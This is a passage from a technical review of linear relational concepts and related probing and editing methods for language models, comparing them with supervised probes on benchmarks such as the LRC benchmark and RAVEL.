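The sum on the right is $P_k s$, the projection of $s$ onto the $k$ input directions to which the operator responds most strongly. Averaging over French cities gives $P_k \bar{s}_F$, where $\bar{s}_F$ is their mean subject vector. The LRC for France is then the mean vector for French cities without the components that have little influence on the model's answer about a city's country. If the vectors also encode a city's size, and the operator for "located in country" barely responds to size, the projection removes it.

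This agrees with *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026), which describes an LRC as a prototype of the subjects that share an object. Both a mean-difference probe and an LRC use labels to select which vectors to average, but in an LRC the model's derivatives determine which parts of the average to keep.

Real operators are not exact, and their best-known error has a useful side effect. Let $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{o}$ be the average subject and object vectors of the examples used to estimate $W$ and $b$. If the derivatives at those examples are similar, $b$ is close to $\bar{o} - W\bar{s}$, and for France

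$$W_k^\dagger(o - b) \approx P_k \bar{s} + W_k^\dagger(o - \bar{o})$$

The first term is the same for every country, and only the second is specific to France. As the need for $\beta$ in the LRE shows, $W$ underestimates how much the output changes from one subject to another. Call the factor by which it does so $\gamma$. Inverting a slope that is too small gives a change that is too large, so the expression becomes

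$$P_k\big[\bar{s} + \gamma\,(\bar{s}_F - \bar{s})\big]$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is again the projected average of French cities, and with $\gamma = 3$ it lies three times as far from the average city in the same direction. Features that all cities share don't help tell countries apart, so exaggerating the differences probably improves the classifier. The size of the effect in practice is unclear, because Hernandez and colleagues measured the factor for outputs at the final layer, and it may be smaller over the few layers that an LRC spans.

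### The transpose as an alternative

There is a way to get attribute probes from an operator without inverting anything. One can apply the operator to a subject and take the dot product of the result with the object vector:

$$o \cdot (Ws + b) = (W^\top o) \cdot s + o \cdot b$$

This is a linear probe with weights $W^\top o$, much like the probes hidden in the relational embeddings of Paccanaro and Hinton. In terms of singular directions, the two sets of weights are

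$$W^\top o = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i \cdot o)\, v_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_k^\dagger o = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,(u_i \cdot o)\, v_i$$

The transpose multiplies by each singular value, while the pseudoinverse divides by it. For the operator in the worked example and an object at (2, 2, 0), the transpose gives (4, 2, 0), with more weight on the first coordinate, and the pseudoinverse gives (1, 2, 0), with more weight on the second.

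The pseudoinverse gives the subject vector (1, 2, 0), which the operator maps to this object. This vector is something like a pattern, because it describes what a typical subject looks like. The transpose gives (4, 2, 0), which is something like a filter, because it is the direction in which a small change to the subject raises the match with the object fastest.

The transpose needs no truncation because weak directions get small weights. For the city in the worked example, it selects France using all three coordinates. This contrast also follows from the formulas. Chanin and colleagues compared LRCs with a support vector machine and with averaged subject vectors but not with the transpose, so their results do not show whether inverting the operator improves accuracy over simply transposing it.

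### Choosing the rank

When Chanin and colleagues varied the rank of the truncated inverse in Llama 2 7B, performance peaked near rank 200 of a possible 4,096 and was much better than with a full inverse. They note that this rank discards over 95% of the matrix. That figure is the share of directions discarded. The remaining directions have the largest singular values, so they may account for much more than 5% of what the operator does.

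Sakata and colleagues found a similar optimum in newer models. They applied the method to hierarchies, such as Osaka in Japan and Japan in Eastern Asia, with a separate operator for each level. Scores peaked at a rank of about 150 to 250. The settings chosen in the two studies were:

| Model | Coordinates | Layers | Subject layer | Object layer | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4,096 | 28 | 14 | 20 | 192 |
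| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 17 | 21 | 192 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 28 | 12 | 15 | 128 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 12 | 21 | 160 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 36 | 20 | 27 | 192 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 40 | 25 | 28 | 256 |

In every case the best rank is between 3.9% and 5% of the number of coordinates. Sakata and colleagues conclude that a subspace of roughly 150 to 250 dimensions encodes the hierarchy, but the best rank is weak evidence for that number. Above that rank, the errors from adding another direction outweigh the information gained, so the best rank depends on how accurately the researchers estimated $W$. It might well be higher if they had more examples for fitting $W$.

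The classifier also uses far fewer directions for many relations. A relation with five possible objects has five LRCs. The rank of the inverse affects where they point, but they span at most five dimensions whatever the rank.

Researchers have to choose these settings for each model, since none of them comes from theory. The example in *Basic usage*, the guide to the Linear-Relational software library for this method, uses a rank of 50 and maps from layer 8 to layer 10. Sakata and colleagues searched for the combination with the highest average of accuracy and edit success, which may make their reported scores somewhat too high.

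### Choosing the layers

To estimate what the new definition of the object vector contributes, Chanin and colleagues also built LRCs from the object's first token at the final layer, as in the original LRE. Accuracy fell from 81% to 74% in Llama 2 and from 81% to 78% in GPT-J, but edits were no less successful.

This comparison changes both the layer and the averaging over tokens, but other results suggest that the layer matters more. In Llama 2, Chanin and colleagues kept the subject layer at 17 and tried every object layer from 18 to the last. Earlier object layers gave better accuracy even for single-token objects, where there is nothing to average, and the improvement was larger for multi-token objects. In GPT-J, about 98% of the test examples had single-token objects, so averaging can hardly explain the gain there, which is small compared with the variation between runs.

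There are at least two plausible reasons why earlier layers work better. The operator has fewer nonlinear layers to approximate, and the last layers may replace information about the object with information about the next token, as they seem to do with subjects. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

The choice of subject layer is a compromise between accuracy and editing. With the object layer at 22, accuracy in Llama 2 rose as the subject layer moved up to layer 19, presumably because the MLPs had by then added more facts to the subject vector. Edits, however, worked best with LRCs from earlier layers. Layer 17 was therefore not the most accurate choice. Chanin and colleagues suggest combining LRCs from several layers but did not try it.

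### Why the fitting examples should be mixed

Chanin and colleagues tested how the choice of example affects an LRC by estimating each operator from a single example. In Llama 2, accuracy was 69% when the example had a different object from the LRC, such as a Chinese city for the France direction, but only 31% when it had the same object, such as a French city. They do not know why, but suspect that examples with other objects have a regularizing effect, meaning that they keep the direction from fitting one object too closely.

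The algebra suggests a more specific possibility. With one fitting example, whose vectors are $s_1$ and $o_1$, the constant is exactly $b = o_1 - Ws_1$, and therefore

$$W_k^\dagger(o - b) = P_k s_1 + W_k^\dagger(o - o_1)$$

If the example is a French city, $o$ and $o_1$ both stand for France and the last term is close to zero. The direction for France is then mostly the projected vector of one city, and most of that vector may be common to all cities. If the example is a Chinese city, the last term contains the difference between France and China.

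With an exact operator, this would make hardly any difference, because adding the difference between France and China to a Chinese city would give a French one. But the slope of $W$ is too small, and its inverse exaggerates the difference. Suppose that the projected vectors are (10, 1, 0) for every French city and (10, 0, 1) for every Chinese one, and that the exaggeration is threefold. The directions for the two countries are then:

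| Fitting example | France | China | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| Other country | (10, 3, −2) | (10, −2, 3) | 0.78 |

Directions that are almost parallel give almost equal scores, so small errors can decide the classification. Each LRC in this experiment also comes from its own operator, which adds error because some operators will preserve more of the common part than others. Chanin and colleagues did not test this explanation. One could test it by subtracting the relation's average LRC from each LRC before scaling. If the common part is the problem, accuracy with same-country examples should then recover much of the difference.

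Whatever the cause, it is better to estimate the operator from examples with many different objects. One example with the wrong object already achieves 69% accuracy, and the full method, with up to 20 examples, adds another 12 points. Average accuracy varied by only one or two points between random splits of the data, but Chanin and colleagues report that performance still depends on which examples they use, and they expect that choosing them more carefully would improve it.

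### Limits of the method

The classifier always returns exactly one object. Chanin and colleagues tested it only under the assumption that each subject has a single object in a relation, which fails for films with several genres. Because an LRC has no constant term, it also has no natural threshold for deciding that a subject has no object, for example that a banana isn't located in any country. A researcher could set a threshold for each attribute, but would need labelled examples both with and without the attribute.

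Every object also needs at least one training prompt, so the method cannot classify a city as Peruvian if the training data contains no Peruvian city. The operator is less restricted. Sakata and colleagues estimated operators from locations in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the operators identified the right parent, such as the country of a city, in 68% of cases with multiple-choice prompts and 71% with plain statements, averaged over the levels of the hierarchy. The matrix therefore captures something about the relation that also applies to countries not used to estimate it, although each new country still requires an object vector. Valer and colleagues avoid the need for ready-made triples by fitting probes to the model's own answers.

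A model can answer a prompt correctly by guessing, so removing the prompts it gets wrong does not ensure that it knows the remaining facts. GPT-J answers "Clint Eastwood" when asked to name the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. The same guess would be correct for a real child of Clint Eastwood, and the prompt would pass the filter. The resulting LRC might detect the surname rather than a stored fact about the family. Chanin and colleagues expect the method would work much better without such cases, but it is hard to tell a guess from knowledge when both produce the same answer.

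Finally, an LRC can only detect attributes that are encoded in the subject vector. Geva and colleagues observed that attention sometimes supplies an attribute directly to the end of the prompt, without the attribute first appearing at the subject. For such facts, the model answers correctly and the prompt passes the filter, but the inverse can't recover the attribute at "Paris" because it isn't there.

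## Direct comparisons of operator-based and supervised probes

An LRC and a supervised probe are both lists of weights for the subject vector, so researchers can fit them to the same subjects and compare their errors. Chanin and colleagues did this and report that LRCs are more accurate. Valer and colleagues instead compared trained probes with the LRE, and the trained probes usually did better. The studies differ in task, prompts and, above all, the amount of training data, which strongly affects the ranking.

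### What each method needs

Anyone who can read a model's hidden states can usually compute its derivatives too, so requiring derivatives mostly adds time and memory. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, computing the full matrix of derivatives takes 4,096 backward passes per example.

| Method | Labels | Derivatives | Main cost | Output | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
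| Class means | Subjects with known objects | No | One pass per subject | One direction per object | Layer, list of objects |
| Supervised probe | Subjects with known objects, preferably many | No | One pass per subject, then a quick fit | One direction per object, usually with a constant | Layer, list of objects, penalty |
| Probe trained on the model's answers | None, but many texts | No | Two passes per text, then a fit | A probability for each listed answer | Layer, question, list of answers |
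| LRE | About five to eight examples per relation | Yes | Thousands of backward passes per example | A vector that the unembedding can turn into any token | Subject layer, wording of the relation, $\beta$ |
| LRC | As for the LRE, plus at least one subject per object | Yes | As for the LRE, plus one matrix inversion | One direction per object | Two layers, rank, wording, list of objects |

### The LRC benchmark

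The benchmark of Chanin and colleagues uses up to 39 relations with 10,671 subject–object pairs. They held out half of each object's subjects for testing where possible and repeated everything with five random splits.

They compared LRCs with two supervised baselines, a linear support vector machine without a constant and the plain average of the training subjects for each object. All methods read the subject vector at the same layer. A method is right when the correct object gets the highest score. Averaged over relations, with the standard deviation over the five splits, accuracy was:

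| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.81 ± 0.02 |
| LRC from the object's first token at the final layer | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 ± 0.02 | 0.75 ± 0.02 |
| Class means | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.03 |

LRCs lead the support vector machine by eight points in Llama and six in GPT-J. In Llama, nearly all of this lead depends on the choice of object vector. The lead falls to one point when that vector comes from the object's first token at the final layer, as in the original LRE.

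### Relations or examples

An average over relations gives a relation with ten test subjects the same weight as one with five hundred. For their significance tests, Chanin and colleagues counted every test subject equally instead, and the picture changed:

| Split | Llama: LRC | Llama: SVM | p-value | GPT-J: LRC | GPT-J: SVM | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.2% | 81.1% | 0.0009 | 82.5% | 79.3% | 0.007 |
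| 2 | 84.5% | 80.4% | 0.00001 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 83.9% | 80.8% | 0.0009 | 78.4% | 81.6% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 83.8% | 81.6% | 0.016 | 78.9% | 79.1% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 84.3% | 80.3% | 0.00002 | 81.2% | 78.9% | 0.05 |

In Llama, the LRCs' lead in accuracy shrinks from eight points to about three (84.1% against 80.8%), though it appears in every split. In GPT-J it is only half a point (80.3% against 79.8%), which Chanin and colleagues say is not significant. One GPT-J split favours the LRC and another favours the support vector machine by the same margin, each with a p-value below 0.01. The LRCs' advantage in edits is larger and holds in both models.

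The gap can shrink like this only if it is wider on relations with few examples. If the two methods tied on one relation with 500 test subjects, and the LRC led by ten points on nine relations with ten subjects each, its average lead would be nine points over relations but 1.5 points over subjects. The real data are similarly uneven, with about 450 pairs for each factual relation and about 30 for each relation about stereotypes, half of them for testing.

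The shortage is worse than these numbers suggest because the pairs are spread over the objects, many of which have only one training subject. A support vector machine for "located in country: Peru" then has to find a direction from one Peruvian city and a set of cities elsewhere. The LRC for Peru also uses just one object vector, but its matrix comes from examples with other objects, so it uses information about the relation that isn't in the support vector machine's training data. This probably explains a good part of the lead, although nobody has tested it by varying the number of subjects per object.

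Chanin and colleagues computed their p-values with a test that treats the two methods' results as if they came from different subjects, although both methods classified the same ones. A paired test would be more sensitive. The test also treats subjects as independent, which overstates the significance because all the subjects in a relation share one operator. If that operator happens to be good, a large relation contributes hundreds of correct answers. The relevant sample size for predicting whether LRCs would win on new relations is the number of relations, which is at most 39. On GPT-J, the LRC was ahead on most of them but not all.

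### How strong the baselines were

With so little data, another supervised probe might do better than a "standard" support vector machine. The comparison could have come out differently in several ways.

The missing constant probably matters least. Let $m$ be the average subject vector and write each subject vector as $s = m + d$. If a probe has weights $u$ and needs a constant $c$, it can use the weights $u + \frac{c}{\|m\|^2}\,m$ instead, which give

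$$u \cdot s + c + c\,\frac{m \cdot d}{\|m\|^2}$$

The last term is small if $m$ is long compared with the differences between subjects, so the probe gets its constant with almost no side effects. But a long $m$ hurts class means, because every class mean contains it, which makes the directions for different countries nearly parallel. Subtracting $m$ from the class means would be easy, and without that baseline it is hard to know how much of the LRC's 11-point lead over class means in Llama comes from the model's derivatives.

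Regularization could matter more. With one or two positive examples and 4,096 weights, the penalty largely determines the direction, and Chanin and colleagues do not report tuning it. They also describe no validation set, only a training half and a test half, and their curves for different layers and ranks show results on the same benchmark. But they used a single setting for all relations and thousands of test subjects, so I expect that luck alone inflated the results only a little.

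Uneven tuning is a bigger concern. The LRC's subject layer, object layer and rank were tuned for it. Using an earlier object layer and averaging over the object's tokens together added seven points in Llama. The support vector machine was limited to the LRC's subject layer, which may not be the best layer for the support vector machine.

The prompts also favour the LRC. Each training prompt contains four completed examples so that the derivatives describe the right relation, while the test prompts contain none. A supervised probe does not need these examples, but as Chanin and colleagues describe the procedure, it was trained on subject vectors from prompts that included them and then tested on vectors from prompts that did not. Training it on prompts without examples would have been easy and fairer.

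The most interesting missing baseline is the Fisher discriminant. It estimates its covariance matrix from all the classes together, so the direction for Peru benefits from data on cities in every other country. If it matched the LRC, the LRC's advantage would come from sharing information between objects and not from the model's derivatives.

### Probes trained on the model's own answers

Valer and colleagues avoid labels in a different way. They ask the model a question about a sentence, such as which tense it is in, and record the probability of each permitted answer. A linear probe then has to predict these probabilities from the hidden state at the end of the sentence alone, without the question. For a sentence $s$ and an answer $y$, the probe gives

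$$\hat p(y \mid s) = \frac{\exp(w_y \cdot f(s) + b_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(w_{y'} \cdot f(s) + b_{y'})}$$

where $f(s)$ is the hidden state at the chosen layer, and $w_y$ and $b_y$ are the weights and constant for that answer. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_y p(y \mid s_i, q)\, \log \frac{p(y \mid s_i, q)}{\hat p(y \mid s_i)}$$

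Here $p(y \mid s_i, q)$ is the model's own probability for $y$ given the question $q$, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted answers sum to 1. A relation is strictly linear if some weights make the two distributions equal for every possible text. A weaker definition requires only that the two distributions have the same most likely answer.

A model that gives the same answer to everything would pass either test, because a probe with all weights at zero could copy it. To detect such cases, Valer and colleagues compute a collapse score

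$$C = 1 - H(\bar p) + \overline{H(p)}$$

where $H$ is entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, $\bar p$ is the average answer distribution and $\overline{H(p)}$ is the average entropy of the individual ones. If the model gives every sentence 90% "yes" and 10% "no", the two entropies cancel and $C = 1$. If it is 99% sure of "yes" for half of the sentences and 99% sure of "no" for the rest, $C$ is about 0.08.

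The score also rises when a model is uncertain. A model that gives 70% to "yes" for half of the sentences and 70% to "no" for the other half scores 0.88, even though its top answer varies as much as possible. On tense, Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.57 and Gemma 2 2B scores 0.05. Both get the tense right about equally often, and their scores differ because Gemma is more confident.

The four datasets each have 8,090 to 10,000 sentences, 80% of which are used for training. The questions concern the sentence's language, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. The table gives F1 scores at a middle layer for agreement with the model's top answer. As a control, Valer and colleagues trained the shuffled probe on sentence vectors paired with answers for other sentences.

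| Question | Answers | Llama: probe | Llama: shuffled | Gemma: probe | Gemma: LRE | Gemma: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Tense | 3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Fact or opinion | 2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| True or false | 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

In Llama, the LRE scored no higher than 0.51 on language and tense and came close to the probe only on truth.

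Llama's answers on facts and opinions show why it can be useful to train a probe on the model's answers instead of true labels. Llama did badly at this task, with an F1 of 0.63 against the true labels, just below the 0.64 for always giving the most common label. The probe still matched Llama's answers at 0.88, so it had learned many of the model's mistakes. It may have done so by detecting something correlated with the answers, such as language. The sentences are in five languages, and if Llama labels sentences in some of them as opinions more often, a probe that detects the language could partly predict Llama's answers.

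Gemma looks worse by KL divergence than by F1 score. If the divergence uses natural logarithms, the best prediction that ignores the sentence works out to a divergence of $(1 - C)\ln k$ for $k$ possible answers. For language in Gemma this is about 2.3, and the trained probe reached 2.19. The probe often picked the right language, but its probabilities were hardly better than a fixed guess. In Llama the corresponding numbers are 1.6 and 0.06.

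### Why the LRE did worse

The LRE learned from five sentences instead of thousands. It also needed a different prompt, to which the models gave different answers, so the two methods were not predicting the same thing. With that prompt, Llama was strongly biased towards "False" for opinions, and Gemma towards "Arabic" and "Swahili" for language, so an operator could agree with the model in these cases without capturing the relation.

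Valer and colleagues tuned the LRE separately for each model and question, using a tenth of the data. But in four of the eight cases the best scaling factor $\beta$ was 5, the largest value they tried, so a wider search might have raised some scores.

The choice of training objective explains little. In Llama, a support vector machine trained on the model's top answers agreed with those answers almost as often as the KL-based probe did (0.98, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.93 on the four questions). Its probabilities were much worse, as expected, since it was not trained on them. Valer and colleagues liken it to the probes of Popovič and Färber. An ordinary support vector machine is therefore a strong probe when given thousands of examples, and its weaker results in the LRC benchmark may be due in large part to the small relations there. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar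 effect of data for facts about entities, where larger trained maps revealed linear structure that derivatives from a few examples had not.

The trained probes were also faster, taking about 40 minutes per question for all layers together, compared with 30 minutes for the LRE at one layer. This made it practical to compare layers. Agreement on language and tense was already high in the early layers. Agreement on truth rose towards the middle layers, as did agreement on opinions in Llama.

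Rewording the questions was also practical. Asking the language question in Italian lowered agreement by 6.7 points in Llama, and asking in Italian or Spanish lowered it by 12.5 points on average in Gemma. For the truth question, replacing "True/False" with "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" made almost no difference in Llama but a larger one in Gemma's early layers. The sentence vector is the same whatever the wording, so these changes come from the model's answers. A lower score for Italian means that the answers to that question are harder to predict from the vector, which could be just because the model understands the question less well in Italian.

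These results don't show whether the KL-based probe performs better than the LRC. Valer and colleagues compared their probe with the LRE's forward predictions and report no results for LRCs. They also worked with whole sentences and at most 20 answers, not with names of entities.

### A tuned baseline in a vision-language model

Sakata and colleagues have used LRCs in newer language models, but the most informative comparison with a tuned probe comes from work on images. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, studied Qwen3-VL-4B, which turns an image into vectors and passes them to a language model along with a question. They averaged the vectors that cover an object and estimated the derivative of the language model's hidden state near the output with respect to this average. The question, such as which word best describes the object's colour, takes the place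 of the relation.

From the same derivatives they built two kinds of probe. One follows the LRC recipe, with a truncated pseudoinverse of rank 128 and labelled images for each class. The other is their own method, which uses the transpose of the matrix and takes the unembedding vector of a word such as "yellow" as the object vector, so it needs no labelled images. The supervised baseline was a ridge regression whose penalty they tuned on validation data. With 16 images for each of four classes, accuracy was:

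| Method | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 49.4% | 59.9% | 39.9% | 70.3% | 84.0% |
| Ridge regression | 55.0% | 63.6% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 86.8% |
| LRC recipe | 64.5% | 73.0% | 57.5% | 79.9% | 57.6% |
| Transpose | 72.5% | 78.9% | 65.5% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| The model itself | 90.0% | 89.5% | 74.2% | 90.2% | 82.3% |

The LRC recipe beats the tuned ridge regression on colour, material and shape, ties on activity and loses by 29 points on object names. So tuning the penalty does not always remove the LRC's advantage, which depends heavily on the attribute. de Senneville and colleagues suggest that object identity accounts for most of the variation between image vectors, so a supervised probe trained on few labels picks it up even when the labels are colours. This hurts the probe on colour but helps it on names. By contrast, the derivative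 for a question about colour responds less to the rest of the vector.

If the same holds for text, LRCs should do best on attributes that account for little of the difference between subjects, and supervised probes should do best on attributes that account for most of it. The published results are averaged over relations, so they cannot be used to test this.

The transpose did better than the LRC recipe in every column, and the difference was greatest with a single image per class (69.3% against 38.2% on colour). An inverse magnifies errors in the estimated matrix, which would explain why the gap is widest when there is little data. However, de Senneville and colleagues also changed the object vectors from averages of labelled images to unembedding vectors, so the inversion may not account for the whole difference. On activities in another model, Ministral 3 8B, their method did worse than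 the ridge regression (46% against 70%).

The transpose also takes far less computation when the possible answers are known, because it needs one backward pass per answer instead of one per coordinate. This cut the time per image from 185 seconds for the open-ended version to 0.37 seconds for a yes-or-no question. The same shortcut would apply to an LRE with a short list of answers, so part of the slowness that Valer and colleagues report is avoidable, but an LRC would still need the full matrix in order to invert it.

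### Choosing a method

An LRC is a sensible first choice for a relation with many objects and only one or two known subjects per object, provided that the model can complete a sentence expressing the relation. The Llama benchmark supports this, and the GPT-J benchmark supports it more weakly. With dozens of labelled subjects per object, a regularized supervised probe is simpler and much faster, and there is no good evidence that it is less accurate. Of the methods in the table above, only this probe and class means can be used for attributes that the model cannot state in words.

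The KL-based probe is instead suited to predicting what the model would answer, right or wrong, when there are plenty of texts and no labels. If the objects are not known beforehand, only an operator whose output is passed to the unembedding works, such as an LRE or the method of de Senneville and colleagues. De Senneville and colleagues' method was right 24% of the time on 1,313 object names not used in the estimation, not far below the model's own 29%.

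A learning curve would settle most of the remaining questions. It would test LRCs, transposed operators, centred class means, the Fisher discriminant and a tuned logistic regression on the same subject vectors, with from one to a hundred or more training subjects per object, and with every layer, rank and penalty chosen on separate data. A few of the relations of Hernandez and colleagues are large enough for this. For example, GPT-J correctly places 798 landmarks on five continents, which leaves enough subjects to see at what point, if any, the supervised probes catch up.

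## Evidence from editing subject vectors

A probe can classify every city correctly from a direction that the model's later layers do not use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) mentions a pretrained model in which a probe could detect how a text framed a moral question, although this information had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

A probe's accuracy depends only on the vectors and the labels, whereas the effect of an edit also depends on the rest of the model. A researcher changes the vector for Paris along a direction, runs the remaining layers, and checks whether the model now completes "Paris is located in the country of" with "Germany". If it does, the later layers respond to that change. It is harder to establish whether they rely on the same direction when the vector is unedited.

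### Editing with an inverted operator

Hernandez and colleagues edit a single hidden state. To change the instrument of Miles Davis from trumpet to guitar, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model on Miles Davis and on a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and store the two object vectors $o$ and $o'$.
2. Multiply their difference by the truncated pseudoinverse of the relation's matrix, which gives $\Delta s = W^\dagger(o' - o)$.
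3. Add $\Delta s$ to the subject vector for Miles Davis at one layer.
4. Run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if the first token of "guitar" scores highest in the entire vocabulary.

If the operator were exact, this edit would turn the vector for Miles Davis into something close to the vector for Cat Stevens. The actual edit is larger than the LRE implies. The LRE multiplies $W$ by $\beta$, which is 2.25 in GPT-J, so undoing it should include dividing by $\beta$. Hernandez and colleagues left the division out because edits needed the extra size to work well.

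Averaged over relations, the causality score in GPT-J was 81%, although the operators matched the model's own answers only 59% of the time. The gap appears in all four relations for which Hernandez and colleagues tried several wordings of the prompt:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| adjective, superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| country, capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| athlete, sport | 78–81% | 90% |
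| person, occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

Editing is probably easier than decoding with an operator. An operator has to produce the answer in one linear step, but after an edit, the model's remaining layers can still turn a roughly correct subject vector into the right word. The edit also starts from $o'$, a vector from which the model already predicts "guitar". A high causality score therefore does not mean that the model's computation is more linear than the faithfulness score suggests.

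Across relations, faithfulness and edit success had a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J and almost the same in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. Tuning raised this figure, because Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta$ to make the two scores agree and the other settings to make edits succeed. The correlation was 0.58 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.74 with layers and ranks chosen for faithfulness. Relations with more faithful operators seem easier to edit, but less consistently than the 0.84 correlation suggests.

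Hernandez and colleagues also replaced the vector for Miles Davis with the vector for Cat Stevens, as an upper limit on what an edit at that position could achieve. For the relations they plotted, the LRE edit came close to this limit at every layer. Inserting $o'$ or the unembedding vector of "guitar" at the subject gave different results from the LRE edit, so the LRE edit does more than insert the answer at the subject's position.

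The comparison with complete replacement also shows that an edit can score well on causality even if it changes more than the intended attribute. Complete replacement changes all the information in the vector about Miles Davis, yet it counts as a success if the model answers "guitar". In another example, an edit changed the past tense of "close" to "walked". Only "walk" has that past tense, so the edit had to move the vector towards a different word.

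### Editing with attribute directions

Chanin and colleagues use the probes themselves. Their procedure for Paris is:

1. Pick a new country at random, such as Germany.
2. Take the directions for France and Germany, $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$, each of length 1.
3. At the subject's last token, in every layer, add $\alpha \|h\| (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$ to the hidden state $h$, where $\|h\|$ is its length.
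4. Run the model. The edit succeeds if "Germany" is now more probable than "France".

The probability used for a name of several tokens is the lowest probability of any of its tokens. The scale $\alpha$ is 0.075 in Llama 2 7B and 0.05 in GPT-J. The total edit is larger than $\alpha$ suggests, because each layer adds to the vector it receives and so the changes accumulate. If the length of the hidden state stayed constant, editing ten layers in Llama would move it by three quarters of its length along each of the two directions.

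This criterion is easier to meet than the one Hernandez and colleagues use. Suppose that after an edit the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Germany" 3% and "France" 2%. Chanin and colleagues would count the edit as a success, but Hernandez and colleagues would count it as a failure. Under the easier criterion, an edit that only erased the country of Paris could succeed about half the time, since the new country is chosen at random. The two studies also edit different numbers of layers and use different sets of relations, so the LRE's 0.81 in GPT-J cannot be meaningfully compared with the LRC's 0.84.

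Within the study by Chanin and colleagues, the scores are comparable:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| LRC | 0.78 ± 0.02 | 0.84 ± 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.76 ± 0.01 |
| Class means | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.02 |

These figures are averages over relations. If every test subject counts equally, the LRCs' lead over the support vector machine grows to 12 points in Llama (74% against 62%) and 15 in GPT-J (72% against 57%), whereas their lead in classification accuracy shrank with the same weighting. The editing advantage therefore does not depend on small relations, and it is better evidence than classification accuracy that derivatives provide information that labels alone do not.

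One weakness of this comparison is that the size of an edit depends on the angle between the old and new directions. The difference between two directions of length 1 has length 1.41 if they are perpendicular, but 0.45 if their cosine is 0.9. Chanin and colleagues report one value of $\alpha$ per model, not one per method, so a method with nearly parallel directions would make smaller edits. This probably puts class means at a disadvantage, because their directions tend to be nearly parallel. In Llama they score three points lower than the support vector machine in accuracy but 14 points lower in editing. Giving all edits the same length would show how much of the difference is due to direction.

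### Why earlier layers are better for editing

Single-layer edits with an LRE become less successful in later layers, even where the LRE is still faithful. Replacing the whole subject vector fails at similar layers, so a poor estimate of $W$ is not the main cause. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that information about the original subject bypasses the edit. For example, attention may already have carried "France" from earlier layers to the end of the prompt before a researcher edits "Paris" at a late layer. Agarwal's whole-vector swaps worked in early and middle layers, which fits this explanation.

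Chanin and colleagues edited every layer to prevent such leakage. Even so, in both models LRCs from early layers gave the best edits, while those from later layers (up to layer 19 in Llama) classified better. They suspect this trade-off comes from relying on a single pair of layers.

A more specific explanation is that attention reads the subject mostly in the middle layers, so an effective edit has to match the form the attribute has there. Information added to the subject vector in later layers would still help a probe but contribute little to the answer. The most accurate probe would then partly measure information that the model hardly uses for that prompt. A good test would be to apply each LRC only near the layer it came from. If the explanation is right, a direction from layer 19 should have little effect on the answer even at full strength.

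### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An edit that changes Paris's country to Japan might also change its language, time zone and other attributes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for measuring these side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Its 3,552 cities have six attributes: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

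The test copies part of a vector from one run of the model into another. The model processes "Tokyo is a large city", and the researcher copies the part of Tokyo's vector that supposedly holds the continent into a run on "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change to "Asia". If the researcher copies the same part into a run on "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French". The Cause score is the share of targeted answers that change as intended, the Iso score is the share of other answers that stay the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

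An edit that did nothing would score about 50%, with no targeted answers changed and all others preserved. This makes the results on Llama 2 7B look modest:

| What the method copies | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
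| Directions trained to change the target (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Directions also trained to preserve the rest (MDAS) | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions so that copying along them produces the desired answer. The probe directions come from a method that finds the part of the vector whose removal most hurts a linear classifier. Editing along the probe directions did no better than not editing at all, which is strong evidence that a direction used to read an attribute may not be a good way to change that attribute alone.

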